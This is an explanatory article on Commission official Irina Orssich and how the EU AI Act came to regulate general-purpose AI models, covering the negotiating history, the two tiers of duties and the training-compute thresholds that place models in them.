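# Irina Orssich on general-purpose AI models in the EU AI Act

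## Orssich's role and the record of her public statements

Irina Orssich is a German lawyer and European Commission official who has long coordinated policy on artificial intelligence. She helped make the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, and then helped put it into practice. The Act includes rules for general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many products. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021, which Orssich worked on and explained in public that summer, had no such rules. Negotiators added them later, and she summarized them in a short book chapter published in 2025.

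### The law and its vocabulary

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts uses of AI by the harm they can do, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or character) and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on apps that generate non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material, was added by a later amending law, the AI Omnibus, and takes effect in December 2026.

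The level below the bans covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. These remain legal, but the provider (the Act's term for the company or body that develops a system and places it on the EU market) must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. The third level requires openness, so people who talk to a chatbot should know that it is a machine. Everything else, which is most AI, carries no new obligations.

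All four levels apply to AI systems rather than to the models underneath them. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that OpenAI built on the model GPT-4. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, describes general-purpose models as the basis for a range of "downstream" systems, built by the same company or by others. A bank's credit-scoring tool is assigned to a level according to its use, but the model underneath may also draft emails for a travel agency. The final Act therefore deals with general-purpose models separately, with basic duties for all of them and further duties for those that pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable or influential models.

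The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and proposes laws like the AI Act. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each prepare amendments and must then agree on a single text. They usually do this in a trilogue, a negotiation that the Commission also attends. Commission officials therefore write the first draft and help broker an agreement on the final text, but they have no vote on it. By the time Orssich, a Commission official, explained the law in 2025, much of it was no longer what the Commission had proposed.

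### From state aid law to the AI Office

According to Knowledge4Innovation's speaker biography, *Irina Orssich*, she studied law in Freiburg and European law in Saarbrücken, and passed the second state examination, which completes a German lawyer's training, in Berlin. Before working on AI, she held posts in audiovisual policy and advised on competition law and state aid law, the rules on when governments may subsidise companies. *Irina Orssich*, a profile by the Washington think tank ITIF, adds regional development to the list and describes her as the senior officer coordinating AI policy in DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital affairs. It also lists discussions on European AI strategy from April 2019 onwards, well before chatbots made the subject popular.

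By June 2021 she was leading the department's AI policy team. Sources give her title as "Team Leader" or "Head of Sector", which seem to describe the same job. Another speaker biography, TU Wien's *Irina Orssich*, lists the ethical and regulatory sides of AI as her responsibilities.

Her later work is harder to date. The Commission decided on 24 January 2024 to set up the AI Office, its department for supervising general-purpose AI models, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The most recent dated description of her job is in the conference volume *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues, 2025). In the introduction, Antje von Ungern-Sternberg, a law professor in Trier, places Orssich in both DG CONNECT and the new AI Office and describes her as responsible for the Commission's implementation of the Act. The OECD's profile *Irina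 Orssich* lists her as Head of Sector for AI Policy and a member of two OECD expert groups, one on AI incidents and one on risk and accountability. This profile, which is undated, is the source for her title in late 2026.

The biographies of Orssich contain less about her part in the negotiations than a passing remark by her colleague Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin who followed the drafting as an outside academic. Bryson writes in the Trier volume that, unlike Orssich, she was not among the "heroes in the room for the final 37 hours of the trilogue". So Orssich was present when the negotiators settled the Act, but Bryson does not report what, if anything, Orssich argued there.

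The written record of Orssich's statements on the Act is small. It consists of lecture slides and the transcript of an hour-long interview, both from June 2021, and a 2025 chapter of under three pages, which has one paragraph on general-purpose AI models. In all three, she explains official policy to outsiders without recounting the negotiations or criticising their result.

### The 2021 lecture and a law built on purposes

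On 8 June 2021, seven weeks after the Commission published its proposal for the AI Act, Orssich gave an online lecture about it at TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna. Erich Prem, a researcher there, moderated and responded. According to the abstract, in TU Wien's *The New EU Proposal for AI Regulation* (2021), the lecture would explain the proposal's objectives and instruments. The abstract also mentions debate about the proposal's "appropriateness, omissions, specificity, and practicability", but does not specify the omissions.

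In her slides Orssich (2021) presented the pyramid of four risk levels that the Commission still uses. A system could become high-risk by two routes. The first was to be a safety component of a product that already needed a third-party check, such as a medical device or a machine. The second was to serve a listed use in one of eight areas:

- biometric identification and categorisation
- critical infrastructure
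- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A high-risk system then had to meet requirements on training data, documentation and logging, information for users, human oversight, and robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity, all within a risk management process. Orssich added that all these requirements applied in light of the system's intended purpose.

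Nine days later Philippe Lorenz, who ran an AI governance project at the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, interviewed her online. In the transcript, published as *Shaping the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), she explained the reasoning behind the design. "We decided not to regulate an entire technology", she said; the Commission had chosen to regulate use cases, and only where it saw a risk to safety or fundamental rights that existing law did not already handle. Her model was product safety law. Just as a manufacturer has a car tested before selling it, the developer of a high-risk AI system would put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the legal requirements, before it reached the market. One assessment would cover all of Europe. She contrasted this with the EU's data protection law, under which each city that wants face recognition on its streets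 has to assess its own deployment.

The scheme works well enough for a recruitment tool. The tool's purpose is to rank applicants, and employment is on the list of high-risk uses, so the tool is high-risk. The purpose also determines what the requirements mean. "Representative" training data must resemble the people who will apply, and human oversight means that someone checks the ranking before anyone is turned down because of it. Orssich made the same point when she said that a person can review a credit score, but that the same kind of oversight makes no sense in a self-driving car, where a human needs ten seconds or more to react.

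When the same steps are applied to a large language model, its developer has no particular intended purpose to give. The model is not a safety component or a tool for hiring or policing, though someone could make it into one. Without a listed use, it falls at the bottom of the pyramid, among the systems with no mandatory obligations. A chatbot built on the model would be one level up, where the only duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. If a small firm used the model to screen job applicants, the firm would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to give the authorities, in Orssich's paraphrase of the proposal, detailed documentation of how the AI was built. The model's developer would have much of that knowledge but no obligation to the authorities.

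Declaring the model high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring would not have helped much either. Its developer would then have had to show that the training data were representative without knowing which people they should represent, and design oversight for decisions that other companies had not yet thought of making. Requirements that depend on a purpose are hard to apply to a model without one, at any level of the pyramid.

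Orssich told Stiftung Neue Verantwortung that the list of high-risk uses was in an annex so that the Commission could update it, since "there might be things we just don't think of today". But the update she described would add further use cases, and a general-purpose model is not a use case. When an audience member asked how a single check could suffice for software that keeps changing, she said that a significant change would trigger a second assessment, and she tied significance to the system's purpose. Both ways of keeping the law current depended on a specific use or purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks.

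Orssich did not discuss general-purpose AI models in the slides or in the interview. The words "general purpose" occur once in the slides, before "social scoring". It would be unfair to hold this against her personally, since she was explaining a text that the whole Commission had adopted, and neither Lorenz nor the audience members whose questions he read out asked about these models. She also told Lorenz that the legislative process might produce "something very different from what we were proposing", as it did on general-purpose models.

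During the same hour, a listener asked why the proposal covered only the tip of the pyramid and contained no transparency principle for AI more broadly. Orssich replied that the Commission had not found enough risk to justify one, that data protection law already covered many of the cases, and that the aim had been to balance innovation with obligations on companies. The final Act has no universal transparency principle for AI systems either, but it moves away from regulating use cases alone. It imposes transparency duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, regardless of how the model is later used, with some relief for open-source models.

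Criticism of the purpose-based design grew loud only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, observed that regulators in the EU and elsewhere had focused on conventional models rather than large generative ones. *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023), an essay in Internet Policy Review, called the Act's risk-based approach too limited for such systems. The law firm CMS, looking back over the drafts, attributes the change of course to the success of generative AI, which made a focus on intended use alone seem insufficient.

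Knowledge4Innovation's *AI & Big Data for Innovation Summit 2023* (2023) lists Orssich as a speaker at a working breakfast on 7 March 2023, with a talk on the "state of play of the AI Act" and its implications for innovation, start-ups and the European Green Deal. The programme gives only the talk's title, so it cannot show what she thought about general-purpose models while Parliament and Council were still arguing over them.

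### The Trier chapter

Orssich's one substantial statement on general-purpose AI models is "The AI Act - brief introduction", a chapter in the proceedings of the Institute for Digital Law Trier's 2024 annual meeting. The meeting took place in the city's Electoral Palace on 26 and 27 September, some eight weeks after the Act entered into force. Its topic was whether the Act had balanced innovation against fundamental rights. The institute published the proceedings in 2025 as the fourth volume of its Trier Studies on Digital Law. Orssich's chapter is on pages 7 to 9, between the editor's introduction and Bryson's chapter.

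The text seems to date from around the time of the conference. Orssich writes in the future tense about the bans that "will take effect" on 2 February 2025 and about the codes of practice, the voluntary documents with which providers can show that they meet their duties for general-purpose models. At one point she correctly places the high-risk systems in Annexes I and III of the Act, but later she refers to the regulated products "listed in Annex II", where both the 2021 proposal and her Vienna slides had them. This small slip suggests that the chapter draws on older material. It doesn't affect the substance, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single word in the chapter.

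In a footnote to the title, Orssich takes sole responsibility for the views she expresses and says they do not represent the Commission's official position. Officials who publish under their own names commonly add such a notice. Because of it, nobody can cite the chapter as the Commission's reading of the law, even though Orssich was in charge of implementing that law. The chapter still follows the official line throughout. It describes the four risk levels, the tasks of the AI Office, the dates of application and the AI Pact, a scheme under which companies pledge to comply early, and it offers no opinion that would need the disclaimer.

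Four sentences deal specifically with general-purpose models, which also come up in the passages on supervision and dates. These sentences begin with the aim of ensuring the "trustworthiness" of large AI models, and cover the two tiers of obligations, the codes of practice, an "alert system" for emerging risks, and the influence of discussions among the G7 countries. Orssich had also emphasized trust in 2021, when she told Lorenz that Europeans would use AI happily only if they could trust it and that the legal framework was there to create that trust. She was then justifying rules about uses of AI, and later gave the same justification for rules that also cover the models themselves.

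The chapter barely covers how that change came about, although the editors put it under the heading "Making of the AI Act". Orssich may have said more about the law's origins when she spoke, since Bryson, who spoke after her, mentions her account of the public consultations that preceded the proposal, and the printed text omits them. On general-purpose models, the printed text states only that "a two tiered approach was adopted", and doesn't give who wanted it, who resisted it, or when.

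## How general-purpose AI models entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained one sentence about companies that supply AI models, in a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before a law's binding articles). It asked suppliers of "pre-trained models" and other components to cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies that built on them (quoted in Kutterer, 2024, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*). Kutterer, who had earlier worked in Microsoft's EU government affairs team, explains that the Commission mostly had in mind narrow models trained for a single task, such as classifying images. The Commission expected the maker of a high-risk system to get the information it needed from its supplier. Over the next two and a half years, negotiators argued about how much of that burden to move from the company that uses a model to the company that makes it.

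### The Council's general-purpose AI systems

In November 2021, the Slovenian presidency of the Council explicitly excluded general-purpose AI from the draft Act. The presidency drafts the Council's texts and rotates among the member states every six months, and the French presidency reversed the exclusion in the first half of 2022. It added a title on general-purpose AI systems and extended some of the duties for high-risk systems to providers of general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses. ITIF's *Should the EU Regulate General-Purpose AI Systems?* (2022), which announced a webinar held that September, lists image recognition, speech recognition and translation as examples of what France wanted to cover. It adds that supporters saw the plan as the only way to minimize the risk of later high-risk applications.

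Orssich discussed the French plan at another webinar, organised by SME Europe, a small-business group linked to the centre-right European People's Party. Manelli summarised her remarks for SME Europe in *AI Regulation and its Impact on SMEs*. According to the summary, users of an AI system might be unable to meet the high-risk requirements because they had not taken part in every step of its development. The proposal used "users" to mean the companies and authorities that put a system to work. Providers had been involved since the initial design and were better equipped to comply. Manelli writes that "the driving idea was to share risks".

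Manelli is paraphrasing and presents this as "the argument in favour" of including general-purpose AI, so Orssich may have been explaining the French reasoning rather than giving her own view. The date is also uncertain. The report gives it as "Wednesday September 9th" without a year, and the topic suggests 2022, when 9 September was a Friday. Still, the argument addresses the problem with the 2021 design, which left a small firm to document a model that its supplier had trained.

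The Council adopted its negotiating position under the Czech presidency on 6 December 2022. The new Article 4b covered general-purpose AI systems that customers might use as high-risk systems or as components of them. In a statement to the German Bundestag, Catelijne Muller, president of the AI policy group ALLAI, quoted the article's main provision, under which providers of general-purpose systems had to read every reference to a system's intended purpose in the high-risk rules as "possible use". A provider could then no longer escape the rules because it had no particular purpose in mind.

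But the Council left the requirements to a later implementing act, secondary legislation that the Commission would write under the member states' supervision. Kutterer attributes this to governments' increasingly divergent views. She also points out that a provider could have avoided regulation by prohibiting high-risk uses in its terms of service. The timing was also unlucky, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT only days earlier, and the chatbot had more than 100 million users by January.

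### Parliament's foundation models

Parliament worked more slowly, so it had to take into account ChatGPT, which had been out for half a year when Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. As the law firm Taylor Wessing notes in *AI Act at risk* (2023), this position introduced the term "foundation model" into the legal text. Its Article 28b placed duties on every provider of such a model, regardless of the risk category of the products that others later built with it. Providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, document the model, and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

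A model whose terms of service ruled out hiring and medical uses could have been exempt from the Council's article, but not from Parliament's.

Parliament's case rests on the developer's ability to fix problems that companies building on the model cannot. A developer chooses the training data and can test a model before anyone builds on it. If the model is biased against some group of job applicants, many hiring tools may inherit the bias, and their makers can't retrain the model. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* reports that supporters of such rules drew a comparison with telecoms, likening the model to a wholesale component and arguing that regulation should therefore cover the whole production chain. Some businesses agreed. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* accused Big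 Tech of wanting general-purpose AI left out of the law and called for balanced duties along the chain, since many small developers depend on AI services from a handful of companies. Manelli reports similar reasoning from Orssich.

The weakness of Article 28b was that it treated a university spin-off much like OpenAI. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, an analysis from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, welcomed the duties Parliament proposed but found them short on detail and potentially too burdensome. It argued that applying all of them in full to every provider was unnecessary and would consolidate the position of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A graduated scheme is the obvious compromise if one accepts both Parliament's argument and this objection.

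### Three tiers and a walkout

The Spanish presidency proposed a tiered approach in October 2023. The plan had three tiers, according to *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement by the European AI Forum and the companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic. Every foundation model would have certain transparency duties, and "very capable" ones would have more. The remaining tier was for general-purpose AI systems used on a large scale. Kohn and van Neerven (2023) report in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* that the trilogue of 24 October made some progress on this basis.

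On 7 November the presidency added a plan for enforcement. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that the Commission alone would investigate and enforce certain foundation model duties, and that it could demand access to a model to do so. "High-impact" models would undergo adversarial evaluation, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

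Three days later, negotiators broke off a technical meeting on foundation models and general-purpose systems, the German news service Table.Media reported. France, Germany and Italy would not accept any binding rules for foundation models. Another meeting on 27 November, nine days before the final trilogue, made no progress on the issue, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

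### The case for "mandatory self-regulation"

In a joint paper that November, the three governments opposed the tiers and instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model's capabilities and limits, and an AI governance body could check them. There would be no sanctions at first, though the EU could introduce some later if companies broke their codes.

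The governments mainly argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself, because the risks lie in the applications. Orssich had explained the 2021 proposal in similar terms, so the governments could present themselves as defenders of the original design. They also objected to writing untested norms into law, a reasonable worry because nobody that year had an established way to measure a model's dangers. According to the German broadcaster DW, they warned that strict rules would hurt Europe's own challengers, such as Aleph Alpha.

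Industry associations had been pressing the first of these points for weeks. Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023) describes a letter of 29 September in which groups including the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Business Software Alliance asked negotiators to concentrate on high-risk uses and spare the "building blocks". In Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a press release of 23 November, the German digital association's president, Ralf Wintergerst, called for thoroughness over speed and pointed to the legal uncertainty that remained around EU data protection law after five years. Table.Media reported a letter in which the main French and German industry federations, MEDEF and BDI, rejected the two-tier approach outright. On 27 November DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, published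 a joint statement complaining that the proposals had "diverging and unclear scopes and definitions". The complaint was fair, since the Council was still talking about systems and Parliament about models.

Much of this lobbying was done in the name of small firms, and the best reply came from them. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which says it represents more than 45,000 enterprises, warned that self-regulation by upstream suppliers would shift responsibility to companies further down the supply chain, DW reported. Those companies would still have to meet the high-risk rules, using only what their suppliers chose to disclose. Bareis, a critic of lobbying, drew a harsher conclusion in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, published on 5 December, blaming the influence of large technology companies for the threat to the law.

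The letters show that the three governments' position was similar to what companies asked for, but not that lobbying caused it, since a government can want a national AI champion without being lobbied. Still, "mandatory self-regulation" without sanctions would have been hard to distinguish from a voluntary scheme, at least in its first years, and the proposal did not convincingly address the small firms' complaint.

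### The Commission's compromise and the December text

By late November the Commission had moved beyond its outdated proposal and was taking an active part in the negotiations. According to the International Bar Association, it sided with Parliament in favouring a much stricter framework than France and Germany wanted. It also drafted compromise language. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, a leaked negotiating text of 6 December, marks in bold its changes from a "Commission compromise proposal v2". The Commission had therefore written at least two versions, and the passages not in bold came from its text. Kutterer also writes that the Commission guided the eventual agreement, though the Commission's paper was not public. It is not known who inside the Commission wrote those versions.

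The Spanish presidency had meanwhile sent the member states a draft on 28 November (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). In the covering note, the presidency argued that the Council and Parliament had the same concerns but had looked at different parts of the supply chain. The draft replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and reduced the tiers for models to two. It also kept a version of the Council's earlier idea for general-purpose systems. If customers could use a system directly in at least one high-risk scenario, its provider would have to make it meet requirements that the Commission would specify later.

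The draft included the codes the three governments had wanted, calling them codes of practice, but changed their purpose. The joint paper had proposed codes instead of legal duties. The draft imposed the duties by law, and a company that did not follow an approved code would have to demonstrate compliance in some other adequate way.

Eight days later much of the detail had changed:

| | Draft of 28 November | Text of 6 December |
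|---|---|---|
| Training compute above which a model is presumed to belong in the upper tier | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Separate test for market reach | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | None |
| Model evaluation | All models | Upper tier only |
| Adversarial testing | Not listed | Upper tier |
| Reporting of energy use | A question to governments, for the codes | Upper tier |
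| Commission's means of changing the thresholds | Implementing acts | Delegated acts |

The upper tier became wider and more demanding, while the lower tier lost its most expensive duty. The choice of delegated acts, in the last row of the table, favoured Parliament, which can veto them. The presidency had wanted implementing acts because they give member states more influence. In November, the definition of systemic risk referred to harm to products, capital, services and society, including risks to national security and public health. The December definition added fundamental rights and dropped capital and national security. Developers of open-source models were exempted from most of the basic duties unless their models posed a systemic risk.

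### From the last trilogue to the vote of 2 February

The last trilogue opened on 6 December. According to *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, an account from IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, negotiators had provisional terms for general-purpose AI by early Thursday, 7 December, but then could not agree on police use of AI. They reached a political agreement on the whole Act late on 8 December. Bryson placed Orssich at this 37-hour session.

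According to Kutterer, the deal took much of its substance from Parliament and its structure from the Council, and also borrowed from the EU's two recent laws on digital platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The Digital Services Act already used the idea of systemic risk to justify extra duties for the largest online platforms.

The agreement still needed the governments' formal consent, and for several weeks it was unclear whether France would agree. On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the final text, with its two tiers and binding duties. Parliament voted for it in March.

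### Orssich's explanation and the G7 texts

In her chapter in the volume by Raue and colleagues, Orssich gives one reason for the shape of these rules. She writes that the approach was developed "in light of the global discussions", and gives the G7's principles and code of conduct as her example. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, includes France, Germany and Italy, and the EU takes part in its meetings. Orssich has no known remarks on the dispute itself from the 2023 trilogues or the weeks before the February vote.

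This explanation only partly fits the dates. The G7 opened the Hiroshima process, its discussions on AI, in May 2023 and published both texts on 30 October. The Council had decided to regulate general-purpose systems almost eleven months before that, Parliament had adopted its duties for foundation models in June, and the Spanish presidency had proposed its tiers by 24 October. The finished G7 texts therefore cannot have prompted the decision to regulate models or the idea of tiers. However, Orssich refers to "discussions", which had been going on since May.

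The content of the G7 code fits her account better, at least for the upper tier. The code lists eleven voluntary commitments for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, including testing for risks and reducing them before release, watching for incidents and misuse afterwards, and securing the model against theft. These correspond closely to the duties that the December text set for models with systemic risk.

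A recital in the December text borrows directly from the G7 code. It lists dangers that "international approaches" had identified, among them help with chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city". The code has the same list in almost the same words, which is the best evidence for Orssich's sentence.

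The G7 texts explain much less of the rest, since they contain no tiers and no compute threshold. An American executive order, also of 30 October, did use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the Spanish presidency's November draft had the same figure, so "global discussions" may refer to more than the G7. The duty to give downstream companies the information they need came from the EU's own debate, where the French presidency had raised the underlying problem in 2022.

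The G7 code also left open whether the EU's rules should be binding. The French, German and Italian paper cited the Hiroshima process too, as a model for the codes of conduct that were to replace legal duties. Supporters and opponents of binding rules could therefore both say they were acting in light of the global discussions.

Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, gave a different explanation on the night of the agreement. In a statement published by the European Commission (2023), he said that large general-purpose models had gained prominence while the law was under negotiation and that "our democratic bodies adjusted the legal proposal to these changes". His explanation is compatible with Orssich's, since he explains why rules on models were added and she explains some of what went into them.

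Neither explanation covers the two-tier structure, which negotiators reached through the argument between Parliament and the three governments. Orssich leaves that argument out, but her chapter is so short that the omission is not evidence of a motive. Her description of the upper tier as "very capable and impactful models" does include a term from the negotiations, since "very capable" was the Spanish presidency's label in October 2023.

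## The two tiers of obligations and the compute threshold

Orssich's chapter summarizes the duties for general-purpose AI models in one sentence. All models have "light-touch transparency obligations", and "very capable and impactful models" have additional ones for managing risks. The Act spreads these duties over several articles, and her summary fits some of them better than others. It also leaves out how to identify models in the upper tier. The Act identifies them mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

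### What every provider must do

The basic duties are in Article 53. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, a page in its online edition of the Act, every provider must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including how it was trained and tested, and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties
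- put in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

"Transparency" is a fair word for three of these duties. The second addresses the gap left by the 2021 proposal. The maker of a hiring tool can now expect its supplier to explain the model's training data, inputs, outputs and limits, although trade secrets remain protected. "Light-touch" is also defensible, because nobody has to approve a model before its release and the first tier doesn't oblige developers to look for dangerous capabilities. There is still a fair amount of paperwork. The European Commission's FAQ on these rules lists the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption among the contents of the technical file. The negotiating text of 6 December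 2023 would have required energy figures only from the upper tier.

The copyright duty limits what content a developer may copy, so a developer could disclose everything about its training data and still breach it. EU law lets rights holders opt their works out of text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of content. Under Article 53, the developer must have a policy to identify and respect those opt-outs. If a newspaper's website carries a machine-readable refusal, the developer's crawler should recognise it and not copy the articles.

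Orssich's phrase is too narrow, though it would be harsh to call it an error in so short a text. The Commission's own explanations are more precise. The FAQ refers to "public transparency and copyright-related obligations", and the Commission's questions and answers of March 2025 mention the copyright policy even in their short opening summary.

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), its architecture and information on its use, is exempt from the first two duties on the list and does not have to appoint a representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain that these two duties remain because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training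 data or about how the developer dealt with copyright.

The guidelines also define "open-source" strictly. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. A model available only on the provider's own website, alongside paid advertisements, counts as monetised and loses the exemption. A model with systemic risk also loses the exemption, regardless of its licence.

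### Capable, impactful or both

Providers in the upper tier have four further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. Orssich's phrase "management of risks" describes these duties well. The work starts long before anyone outside the company can use the model, because the Commission's guidelines date a model's life from the beginning of its main training run.

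*Recital 110* lists a broad range of such harms, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The Commission's questions and answers highlight two others from the recital: easier access to chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models.

Orssich's "very capable *and* impactful" is harder to match with the law. The questions and answers use "or", so a model may pose systemic risk either because it is very capable or because it has a significant impact on the EU market for other reasons. The recital on classification, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, also uses "or". On a strict reading, Orssich's "and" would exclude both an extremely capable model with few customers and a mediocre one that is widely used in Europe.

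But the Act's definition of systemic risk is closer to her version. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models and have a significant impact on the market, through their reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, so the definition requires both capability and impact. Article 51 then allows the Commission to add a model with an *equivalent impact*, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that starts from capabilities. She may have used "and" loosely to describe two groups of models. If she meant that a model must meet both conditions, her wording fits the definition but not Article 51.

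### How a model enters the upper tier

The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. The Act defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are difficult to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

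A developer planning a model that will need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train can know before training ends that it will pass the threshold, because training on this scale takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing resources in advance. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the legislators' statement of this reasoning. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will, whichever comes first. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. If the first estimate had been 0.9 × 10²⁵, the developer would not have had to notify the Commission, but it would have had to keep counting operations because the threshold applies to the cumulative total.

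The developer can contest the result when it sends the notice. It has to show that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, for example with benchmark results or forecasts suggesting that it will fall well short of the leading models. Its upper-tier duties continue while the Commission decides. Under the guidelines, the developer can't argue that its safeguards have already made the model safe. This seems right, because checking those safeguards is much of what the upper tier is for, and a developer shouldn't be able to leave that tier by vouching for its own work.

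The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier by designating it, whether or not the model meets the compute threshold. The criteria are in an annex to the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the number of parameters, the training data and the compute first. The Commission can also consider test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it can designate a model whose developer failed to give notice. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider whose model was designated on the annex criteria may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the upper tier and keep it up to date.

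Finally, the Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, although the Commission judges when that need has arisen.

### The lower threshold and a worked example

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a second threshold, 10²³ FLOP, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose at all. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more computation than this and it can generate text or speech, or create images or video from text. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

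This test has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech meets the criterion but is not general-purpose, because it does only one thing. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The working paper on which the Commission consulted in spring 2025 had proposed a threshold of 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the threshold because several of its smaller reference models came from university groups and research non-profits, which it did not consider typical of the developers the Act is meant to cover.

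Developers can estimate where a model falls with a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments on which a language model trains. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards, which gives the factor of six. With 15 trillion tokens of training data the results are:

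| Parameters | Training compute | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9 × 10²² FLOP | Just below the general-purpose criterion |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | First tier |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumed to be in the upper tier |

The two larger models resemble real ones from Meta. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that training Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and places Llama-3 70B just under the threshold. Compute also depends on the amount of training data, so the model with 70 billion parameters would cross the threshold too if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

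Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the largest model in the table, that means more than 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a firm that adapts it to answer customers' questions about their insurance would not normally become a provider.

### The case for counting operations

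The main advantage of compute is that regulators can know it early, whereas they can test a model's capabilities only once it exists and count its users only after release. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute is currently the best metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, is easy to quantify, and can be verified by outsiders. But it recommends using compute only as a first filter. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise describes the thresholds as a trigger for closer attention, such as reporting and evaluations.

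The threshold also spares most small developers the heavier duties. The Commission estimated that a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs tens of millions of euros, more than a university spin-off is likely to spend. This partly answers Bruegel's objection to Parliament's 2023 text.

Outsiders have difficulty verifying whether a model meets the threshold because many developers do not publish how much compute they used. Epoch AI had to infer the compute of several well-known models from their benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model near the threshold in the wrong tier. The AI Office is better placed than a research group working from public data because it can demand documents from the company.

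### Criticism of the threshold and of "systemic risk"

Even supporters of the threshold concede that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. A developer with better data or methods can get the same capabilities from fewer operations. The threshold also counts only operations used for training, so it misses what some newer models gain from computation after training. OpenAI's o1 and o3, for example, use extra computation to reason before they answer, so Epoch AI did not try to infer their training compute from their scores.

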